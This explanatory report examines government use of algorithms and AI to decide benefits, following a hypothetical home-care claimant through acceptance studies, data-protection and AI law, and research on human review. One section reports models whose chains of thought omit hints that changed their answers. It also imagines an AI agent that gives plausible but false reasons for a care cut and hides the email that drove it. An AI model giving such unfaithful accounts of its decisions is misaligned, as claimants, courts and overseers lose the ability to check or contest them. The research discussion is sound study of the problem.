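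In what Pamuk calls a system-level justification, officials defend the goal they set, the way they trained the system to reach it, and its effects on different groups. They can do this even if nobody understands how the model weighs a particular case. Publishing technical details does not replace this justification. Allegheny County has been unusually open about the tool that scores families for the risk of child abuse, yet researchers still disagree about whether it is racially biased. Pamuk thinks the county's officials have not publicly defended the tool's trade-offs to the families it affects most.

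But explaining how the whole system works can't replace giving reasons for each decision. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students who appeared to support them. Pamuk wants the government to say how it defined such support, whether the system affects some nationalities more than others, and how it weighed mistaken revocations against missed sympathisers. Voters and legislators need those answers to judge the policy. But a student who has lost her visa needs to know which post the government objected to, because otherwise she can't show that somebody else wrote it, if that is what happened. Similarly, Maria's council needs to know how the software affects frail people in general, while a court hearing her appeal needs to know why she got six hours.

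### Do AI-written reasons match the real ones?

People do not always give their real reasons either. Jonas might cut Maria's hours because she was rude to him, but give her daughter's weekend visits as the reason. It may therefore seem unfair to demand more of software. Lazar replies that an institution can explain its decisions without knowing what its officials were thinking, by showing what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated similar cases alike. Software could meet the same demands. It is easier to test in one respect, because the municipality can delete the daughter from Maria's file and run the case again to see whether the hours change, whereas Jonas would still know about her.

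Researchers test language models in much the same way. Many models write out a series of steps before answering, known as a chain of thought, and researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In a typical test, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

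Research that traced the computations inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, found that it added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When it was asked how it had found the answer, the model's explanation was that it had added the digits column by column and carried the one. That method is correct, but the explanation left out part of what the model had done.

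Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge what changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Model type and training method affected this rate more than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of their final answers. An agency would normally send a citizen only the final answer.

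These were exam questions, not benefit claims, and the measurements are rough. When Young classified the same responses by different methods, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes evidence that the written steps tend to be faithful when a model needs them to reach the answer, but that models can also keep writing long after they have reached one. Developers may be able to reduce the problem, and *Position* (2026) proposes training models so that their behaviour matches the reasons they give. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that tests of faithfulness are tied to particular tasks, so a good score on one task may not carry over to another.

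The danger that an agency's stated reasons will differ from its real ones is greatest when the same model makes the decision and writes the reasons. Suppose Maria's file includes an email from a finance manager who hopes to keep new clients to six hours of care. An AI agent reads the file, chooses six hours, and writes to Maria that her daughter can help. When Maria proves that her daughter has moved abroad, the agent reconsiders, chooses six hours again, and writes that her walking has improved. Each letter might be reasonable on its own, but neither mentions the email. A court that read only the letters would see how six hours could be justified, but not why the agent chose that number.

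The municipality could test for such influences by deleting the email and running the case again, and by doing the same with a large sample of other files. It could also make the stated reasons determine the result. For example, a model could extract facts from the file, an official could confirm them, and a published rule could convert them into hours. Young describes a similar research method, in which a model translates a problem into code that a program then runs, but it works only for problems that can be stated precisely enough to code. A rule can count the daughter's visits, but it can't settle how much risk of a fall is compatible with living "safely at home", and the reasons for that judgement would still need checking.

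### If every system could be explained

If researchers solved these problems and the municipality could explain every decision faithfully, Danaher's worry about understanding would become much less serious, although people might still need specialists to interpret the explanations. His worry about participation would remain, because Maria could understand a formula without having had any say in it. The municipality would still learn little about her from a prediction based on her postcode, and a supplier that had chosen the formula would still need authority from somebody voters can remove. A method that is easy to explain can also be unlawful, as Robodebt's income averaging was.

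A decision that nobody can explain can still be legitimate. The US Department of Veterans Affairs can check its suicide-risk predictions against later events, and a mistaken warning may lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary phone call to a veteran. The case for accepting an unexplained prediction is strong there, provided that elected representatives know what they have authorised. It is much weaker when the state takes something away from someone. That person should at least be able to get a new decision, with reasons, from someone who does not rely on the same software. Maria's municipality needs to give reasons from the start, because it cannot check her six hours against later events.

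## Do citizens accept decisions made by algorithms?

Citizens may trust software that nobody can explain, or distrust a program even though all its rules are public. Researchers have mostly measured this perceived legitimacy with vignettes, short descriptions of imagined decisions. The researchers vary who decides, or how, and ask people whether the result seems legitimate, fair or trustworthy.

### An EU budget set by AI

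*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, by Starke and Lünich, describes an early experiment conducted in Germany in April 2019. The researchers gave 572 volunteers a text about how the European Union sets its annual budget. In one version politicians decided, in another AI decided alone, and in a third AI proposed a budget and politicians passed it. The budget was the same in all three versions.

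Participants then rated statements on a five-point scale. For input legitimacy, they rated whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput legitimacy, they rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output legitimacy, they rated whether the budget would achieve its goals and, separately, whether they accepted it. The table shows how far ratings fell below those for politicians deciding alone, using the effect size r. Researchers commonly call an r of 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

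| | AI decides alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Throughput legitimacy | 0.15 | no clear difference |
| Output: achieving goals | 0.11 | no clear difference |
| Output: accepting the decision | 0.15 | no clear difference |

AI alone did worse than politicians on every measure, even though it produced an identical budget. Giving politicians the final say closed this gap except on input legitimacy. This exception is plausible, since voters can lobby politicians over a draft budget but have no obvious way to influence software that writes one. But even when politicians decided alone, participants rated citizens' influence at only 1.9 out of 5.

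The experiment's volunteers were better educated than Germans in general, and AI is unlikely to set the EU's budget soon. Setting a budget also means choosing between priorities, which people elect politicians to do. The results may therefore overstate how much people would resist software that applies an existing law to a benefit claim.

### Stakes, errors and supervision

Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022) tested more ordinary decisions, from choosing which potholes a city repairs to deciding which prisoners get parole. In the study, 294 American online workers rated decisions made by a computer program, and another 305 rated the same kinds of decision made by people. Each participant read 30 vignettes and marked how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, from −100 to +100.

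Participants were more critical of high-stakes decisions, whether a program or a person made them. They rated a program's decisions about parole or health services roughly 13 points lower than its decisions about potholes. Ratings of human decisions also fell, by 10 points for parole and 12 for health services. The extra penalty for software was about 5 points at most, so reluctance to let machines decide important matters doesn't explain most of the drop.

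Errors mattered more. A program lost about 11 points for each additional 10 percentage points of wrong decisions, while human decision-makers lost about 15. Participants were therefore harder on people than on software that made mistakes equally often.

Safeguards also had a large effect. Software decisions averaged −26 when the organisation neither told citizens about the software nor supervised it, −4 when it told them, and +9 when it hired a professional to oversee the decisions. Human decisions averaged −9. The vignettes about human decisions did not mention supervision, so this doesn't prove that people prefer supervised software to supervised officials.

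Having a hired professional supervise a program, instead of having no safeguards, raised its rating by 35 points. Cutting its error rate from 40% to 10% raised the rating by 37. The researchers varied the error rate separately from the safeguards, so participants gave the organisation credit for having a supervisor even though the supervisor did not make the decisions more accurate.

*Fair governance with humans and machines* found a similar preference in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants judged decisions fairest when people used a machine's predictions but kept a large role, and least fair when the machine decided alone. They rated purely human decisions as less fair in policing than in the other two areas, which suggests that support for human decision-makers depends on who they are.

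### When people prefer the machine

Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested whether people who expect bias from officials are more willing to accept a machine. In December 2019 they showed 116 Black and 278 white Americans a fictional news story about a dangerous junction, where the local government was considering either a police officer or a red-light camera. The story included a photograph of two officers, either both Black or both white.

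Among Black participants, 59% of those who saw white officers preferred the camera, compared with 43% of those who saw Black officers, according to Université Laval's summary of the study, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*. On a measure that combined preference with fairness, the figures were 69% and 45%. The photograph made no significant difference to white participants. Black participants who saw white officers also worried more about being searched, which 36% ranked among their two most important considerations, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers.

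These percentages are imprecise because so few participants were Black, and a later experiment only partly supported the idea. People in general, and members of racial minorities in particular, preferred minority officials to AI, but minority participants had no clear preference between AI and officials from another group. Hiring more representative officials may therefore win more trust than replacing officials with AI.

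The camera in the news story was also assumed to be neutral. In Chicago, residents of majority-Black ZIP codes received 38% of speed-camera tickets but made up 27% of the population, according to Streetsblog California's *Support for Camera Enforcement Increases When Put in Racial Justice Context* (2022). The city had not concentrated its cameras in those areas. The figures don't show the race of the people fined or how often they sped, but they might lead someone who chose the camera to avoid unequal treatment to reconsider.

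Support for traffic cameras also depends on how advocates present them. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition* (2022), an American survey experiment, found that an argument about racial justice raised the odds of support by 88%, with a plausible range of 11% to more than 200%.

### Do explanations help?

Governments often promise transparency to win acceptance. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) compared two forms of transparency, access to the algorithm and an explanation of its decision. Participants read about either a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explanations raised trust more than access did, and some of the increase extended to the official involved. The effects were not consistent across the two cases.

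Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanations again raised trust, but access mattered too. Transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion.

The content of an explanation may matter little. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) suggests that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation is. An earlier summary of the research, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), reports that having any explanation greatly increased trust, while the type of explanation made little difference. In a second experiment with 1,005 people, telling them what else they could do had a smaller effect.

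Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation was available made people feel they understood an algorithm better. If this holds for government letters, an agency could gain trust by including a link to an explanation, even if nobody reads it.

In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) asked nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy to evaluate six systems, including one in public services. Adding a plain explanation made people only modestly more willing to delegate decisions to them, and concerns about privacy persisted.

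General assurances have even less effect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium in which information about ethical AI barely changed people's trust. Their existing trust in government and their worries about privacy predicted their trust better. Yet respondents to a 2024 Portuguese survey identified transparency and strong regulation as the most important ways to build trust. People may not be good at predicting what would reassure them.

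### Efficiency and the feeling of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) surveyed 1,198 people in Britain for *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, at a time when few people had dealt with AI in a government office. Participants read vignettes about tax administration, welfare claims and risk assessments for bail. Some vignettes described how officials do the work now, while others described how AI could do it, emphasizing the benefits.

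Reading about beneficial AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale. People can apparently welcome a more efficient state while feeling they have less control over it.

Other participants read about the same benefits and then about one of three dangers: that government would become dependent on AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that its workings would be opaque. Their sense of losing control rose to about 5.4, and their trust fell below its level under human officials. Between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted the state to use less AI.

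Wuttke and colleagues call the risk "failure by success" because efficiency wins support for AI, which leads to wider use, which makes the dangers more visible. Their experiment shows how people react when someone points out a danger, but not whether they would notice it on their own. No vignette included a safeguard, such as an appeal to an official, so the experiment also can't show whether people would react as strongly if the government offered one. The comparison with human officials is uneven too, since only the description of the AI listed benefits.

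AI may also help people accept decisions it does not make. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built an AI interviewer that collects people's experiences of a policy issue, and a display that shows those experiences beside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment, 181 people faced decisions that went against their preferences. Using the display made the decisions seem more legitimate and increased trust. This may help people who lose a vote, but Maria has lost hours of care, and hearing why others wanted a smaller care budget might not console her.

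### Imagined and real refusals

The result of a decision probably affects acceptance more than whether a person or an algorithm made it. In one online experiment, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour, and this effect was larger than that of learning that the algorithm was very biased against certain groups. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, found that algorithmic decisions by private firms seemed more legitimate when the outcomes were good. Notices and impact statements generally made no difference. In the study of public bodies, the average score across all vignettes was about −7 for programs and −9 for humans, but raising a program's error rate from 10% to 50% lowered its score by 43 points.

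But reading about a refusal is very different from receiving one. Waldman and Martin's participants spent about 20 seconds on each of 30 vignettes, while Maria would have to live with her six hours for months.

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and a co-author came closer to studying a real refusal. In 2023 they recruited more than 1,500 American online workers, who hoped for a job paying $3 instead of $1. A message told each worker that either an algorithm or a named member of staff had judged them suitable or unsuitable for the better job, but the researchers had actually assigned the jobs at random.

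Workers were less satisfied and put in less effort when an algorithm had assigned them. Whether they got the extra money also mattered. Of the 36% of workers who commented on the decision, about three-quarters had missed out on it. Some protested that an algorithm could not know them. Others made the same complaint about a person, and one wrote, "Daniel is clueless about me".

Several days later, neither the algorithm nor the refusal had changed workers' views on using AI in public policy, but reading experts' comments about AI had. Favourable comments made people 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and unfavourable comments made them 8 points less likely. The comments had little effect on views about using AI to punish individuals, for instance through parole decisions, where opposition was strongest from the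 start. People were more open to AI that allocated help, especially to groups.

People's general opinions of AI in government can therefore differ from their reactions to a particular decision. Someone who supports it may still be angry when it refuses her claim, and may go on supporting it afterwards. This limits how well vignettes can predict reactions to real decisions, although people's reactions to losing $2 are also a poor guide to how they would react to losing a benefit.

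Evidence from real deployments is harder to interpret. Protests followed Britain's exam algorithm in 2020, and Toronto abandoned plans for a data-driven neighbourhood after three years of opposition. These cases show that public resistance can stop a project, but systems that people accept without protest attract much less attention.

Appeal rates are also an imperfect measure of acceptance. People may not know that there is anything to appeal, as happened with Michigan's MiDAS system, or may be too exhausted to try. An agency could learn more by introducing software in some offices before others, giving everyone the same information about appeals, and comparing people who received the same result from an official and from the software. This would show how much of people's anger is about the use of software rather than about being refused.

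### What acceptance can show

Agencies have practical reasons to care about acceptance because, as Waldman and Martin point out, unelected authorities depend on people's willingness to comply. Researchers can also use surveys to learn the standards by which people judge government, and in David Beetham's account those standards are relevant to normative legitimacy. In these experiments, people usually wanted a human to have a substantial role, but they also cared about errors and about being told what was happening.

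High ratings are evidence that citizens accept a system, but much weaker evidence that the government has the right to use it. A council could raise the ratings of its home care software by hiring a supervisor who never changed a decision and publishing an explanation that nobody read. Most residents will never need home care, so they can approve of the software without being harmed by its mistakes.

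People also cannot object to errors they don't notice, and a resident who gets a confident but wrong answer may be satisfied with it. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that the Open Data Institute tested leading language models on tens of thousands of questions about public services and found their answers inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate. The models also repeatedly failed to indicate when they lacked the information to answer.

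Objections can be more informative than approval because they often point to something a court or council can check. If Maria complains that nobody let her give her side before cutting her hours, she has identified a possible fault in the procedure, even if everyone else in town is content.

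## What does the law require when humans and machines decide together?

If nobody let Maria give her side before cutting her hours, she may have a legal case even without a special law on algorithms. Under rules that predate computers, an agency in most democracies needs a legal basis to decide against someone, must usually hear the person first and give reasons, and must allow some form of appeal. The federal court in Arkansas relied on the duty to give reasons when it found the state's notices inadequate, and Robodebt collapsed because its debts had no basis in law.

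Newer laws add duties when software is involved in a decision. Some apply only when software decides alone, and others apply when it merely influences an official. Some require an agency to act before it uses a system on anyone. The laws also differ in who has to act and what someone like Maria can demand.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the oldest of these rules to France, where a 1978 data protection law barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The European Union adopted a broader version in 1995, and since May 2018 that rule has been Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

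Article 22 covers a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 would cover a letter cutting Maria's care if software alone produced it.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidance adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. So if Jonas signs 200 letters a day without looking at them, the decisions still fall under Article 22. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed. On this reading, a municipality can break the law even if Maria never objects.

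The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. A municipality will usually need authorisation by law. It does not provide care under a contract with Maria, and her consent would hardly be voluntary.

Maria's remedies depend on which exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the GDPR itself gives a person the right to obtain human intervention, to put her point of view and to contest the decision. When a national law authorises the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR leaves the details to the legislature. The Netherlands, for example, lets public bodies automate decisions needed to carry out a legal duty or public task, but not by profiling, which means using personal data to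 evaluate or predict things about someone. This permission suits a fixed traffic fine much better than a model that predicts how much care Maria needs.

Her file also contains health data, for which Article 22 sets a stricter test. The municipality would need either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases. If it breaks these rules, she can complain to the data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for any harm.

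### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say it did not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision.

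The same reasoning could apply to the score Jonas uses, which estimates that someone like Maria needs five and a half hours. If he follows the score almost every time, it may count as the decision even though he visits her and signs the letter. The court did not say how often a person must follow a score for it to count as the decision. Its ruling also concerned two private companies, so applying it to a municipality and its supplier is an inference, although Article 22 does not exempt public bodies.

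A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the court had to decide what this meant.

It held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. An organisation might meet the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. In Maria's case, the municipality could say that she would have received eight hours if her daughter lived farther away. A plausible explanation that an AI agent made up afterwards would not satisfy the ruling, because it would not describe the procedure the municipality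 applied.

Suppliers often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The court said an organisation cannot simply refuse on this ground, but must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

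### A Dutch court stops a search for fraud

A system can affect people before anyone makes a decision about them. The Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts to identify people who might be committing fraud. Being flagged did not take away anyone's benefits, but it could lead to an investigation. The government did not automatically tell people they had been flagged, and it kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to it.

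In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But they found the law too opaque and lacking the safeguards needed to check how the system selected people or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal.

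The court found that a SyRI report had a significant effect on a person's private life, so it did not have to decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22. People can therefore use the Convention to challenge software that only advises officials, and a court can strike down the legal basis of a whole system. The claimants included civil-rights organisations and a trade union federation, so the case did not depend on a flagged individual discovering the system and suing.

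### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's rules on data. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with some exceptions. The Commission's version would allow organisations to take such decisions, but only where one of the exceptions applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, called this a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions. The wording of the exceptions would stay much the same, but a court might interpret them more broadly if fully automated decisions were no longer forbidden in principle.

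The Commission also wanted to widen the contract exception so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the same decision.

Member states negotiating in the Council of the EU have gone back and forth on changing Article 22. Their first compromise removed the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A revised draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), amended the article again. It restored the wording about a right, but an explanatory passage still said that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could make it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive.

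*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the May wording survived.

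The European Parliament has not yet settled its position, which Rudl says it should do in February. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament and Council must then agree on a text, and the existing Article 22 applies until they do. The wider contract exception would make little difference to Maria, because her municipality needs a law, not a contract, to authorise automation.

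### The AI Act

The requirements of the EU's AI Act of 2024 depend instead on the system's purpose, even if an official makes every decision. The Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A model that predicts Maria's care hours would almost certainly count as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

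The Act's definition of AI requires some capacity to infer how to produce an output, which excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A coded rule that deducts two hours for a nearby relative would probably fall outside the Act, as would Robodebt's averaging. Article 22 does not have this gap because it applies to automated processing of any kind.

Four articles of the Act are especially relevant to Maria:

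- Article 14 concerns the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a computer even when other evidence shows it is wrong), disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system.
- Article 26 concerns the deployer, here the municipality. It must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them.
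- Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The municipality would have to describe who the system affects, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong, then notify the regulator of the results.
- Article 86 gives Maria a right to a clear explanation from the municipality of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. She has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

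None of these articles requires a human to decide each claim. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, and a municipality could in principle comply by having staff monitor thousands of automated decisions and step in when something looks wrong. Article 22 and national law still determine whether the software may issue those decisions by itself. Article 86 covers cases in which Jonas really did decide, provided that he relied on the system's output.

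Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This regulation is separate from the proposal on data.

A system on the market before December 2027 generally has to meet the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies it, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If Maria's municipality bought an existing model today, it might have more than three and a half years before those duties applied.

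The start date of Article 86 is less clear, because the article is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties. A claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. The municipality could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027.

Some transparency duties did start on time. Since August 2026, people dealing directly with an AI system must generally be told that it is one. If the municipality's AI agent writes to Maria's doctor to ask about her hip, the doctor should know that the message comes from an AI system and not an official.

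### Germany and the United Kingdom

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the agency neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A computer may therefore issue a fixed fee, but it may not decide whether a bar can have a terrace when that means weighing the owner's wishes against the neighbourhood's interest in quiet. Software can still prepare that decision for an official.

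Maria's claim would probably come under a different provision, because Germany has a separate procedural code for social benefits. Section 31a of that code allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case, and it does not mention discretion. It also requires the agency to consider important facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. If Maria writes in her application, "my daughter comes on Sundays, but she has a bad back", that seems to be a reason for an official to deal with her case. If the agency ignored it, she could file an objection and then go to a social court.

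The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally use software alone to make significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

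The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The relaxation does not cover health data or other especially sensitive information. A British council would need either Maria's explicit consent to fully automate her claim, or both legal authority for the decision and a substantial public interest. For home care, British law therefore remains closer to EU law than the general description of the reform suggests.

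### Canada, the United States and Australia

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, governs the federal government's own use of systems that assist or replace an official's judgement. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four levels, according to how serious and how reversible its effects could be.

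Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Departments must also tell people in advance that they automate decisions, explain how and why they reached a result, and say how to challenge it. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, is responsible for the directive, which binds federal departments but not provinces or municipalities. Someone who loses a benefit cannot sue simply because a department broke the directive, but can ask a court to review whether the decision was fair and reasonable.

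The United States also relies on instructions to its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 of March 2024, though some papers published in 2026 still cite the older memorandum as current. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety.

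Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and ensure suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices and must stop using systems that do not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. M-25-21 dropped the older memorandum's requirements that agencies notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them opt out in favour of a human.

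The memorandum creates no rights that a person can enforce in court, and it does not bind the states, which run home care under Medicaid. Someone in Tammy Dobbs's position would still have to rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process and on federal Medicaid law, which require proper notice of a cut and an opportunity for a hearing.

Australia's social security legislation, which predates Robodebt, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to decide claims, and treats each decision as the department head's own. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language when they automate decisions, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a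 framework in November 2024.

Parliament has passed narrower reforms. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations, including federal agencies, to say in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of significant decisions those programs make or directly support. The duty covers decision support, but it requires only a general description, not an explanation of any individual result.

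The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old appeals body in October 2024. It must publish decisions that raise significant points of law or have significant implications for government policy. The first-level rulings against Robodebt had not been published.

### Maria's claim under each set of rules

The table assumes that the agency gives Maria fewer hours than she asked for, and that software either helps to set those hours or sets them alone. Ordinary rights of appeal also apply.

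| Rules | When they apply | What the agency must do | What Maria can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software decides alone, an official only rubber-stamps the result, or possibly an official relies heavily on a score | Have her explicit consent or a law that permits automation, protects her and meets the stricter test for health data | An explanation of the method applied to her data, the safeguards in that law, and a complaint or court case |
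| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 | The system seriously interferes with her private life, even without a decision | Act under a law that is clear enough and has adequate safeguards | A court ruling that the system's legal basis is invalid or cannot apply |
| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | A predictive model or AI agent influences the result, but not if a program only applies hand-written rules | Assess the effects on rights, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs and tell her about it | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
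| German social law | Software alone issues the decision | Pass the claim to an official if her circumstances give reason to, and consider facts the software would miss | An objection, then a case in the social court |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No human is meaningfully involved | Have her explicit consent, or legal authority and a substantial public interest, because her file contains health data | Information, a chance to give her side, human intervention and a way to contest the result |
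| Canada's directive | A federal department uses the system to decide or to assist an official | Complete and publish an impact assessment, explain the decision, and have a human make it if the system is at one of the two higher levels | Information about how to challenge the decision, and judicial review |
| Australia's privacy reform, from 10 December 2026 | A program makes the decision or directly supports it | Describe the kinds of decisions and personal information in its privacy policy | Access to that policy, and review of her own case under other laws |
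| US memorandum M-25-21 | A federal agency uses AI output as a principal basis for the decision, but not if a state runs the programme | Test, assess and monitor the system, and train its operators | Human review and an appeal where appropriate, but no right to sue under the memorandum |

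## Does human review of automated decisions work?

Many laws on automated decisions rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. This works only if the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) compares the assumptions behind human oversight policies with research on how people use algorithms. It examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world, which prescribe three kinds of human role. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which usually implies that reviewers can overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and consider other information.

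Green finds two flaws in policies that require human review of automated decisions. People can't reliably do the review, and the policies lend credibility to systems that may be too faulty to use.

### Following bad advice

Psychologists documented automation bias in aviation and medicine long before governments began using machine learning. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

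Officials also reject an algorithm's advice, and not always for good reasons. In several parts of the United States, judges have often detained defendants whom a risk-assessment tool recommended releasing. Green considers these overrides harmful, though that judgment depends partly on how many defendants one thinks should await trial at home. He also cites a finding that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, a practice that is harder to defend.

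Three experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people defer to a computer more than to a human adviser. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were not clearly more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, though they may still have followed bad advice from either.

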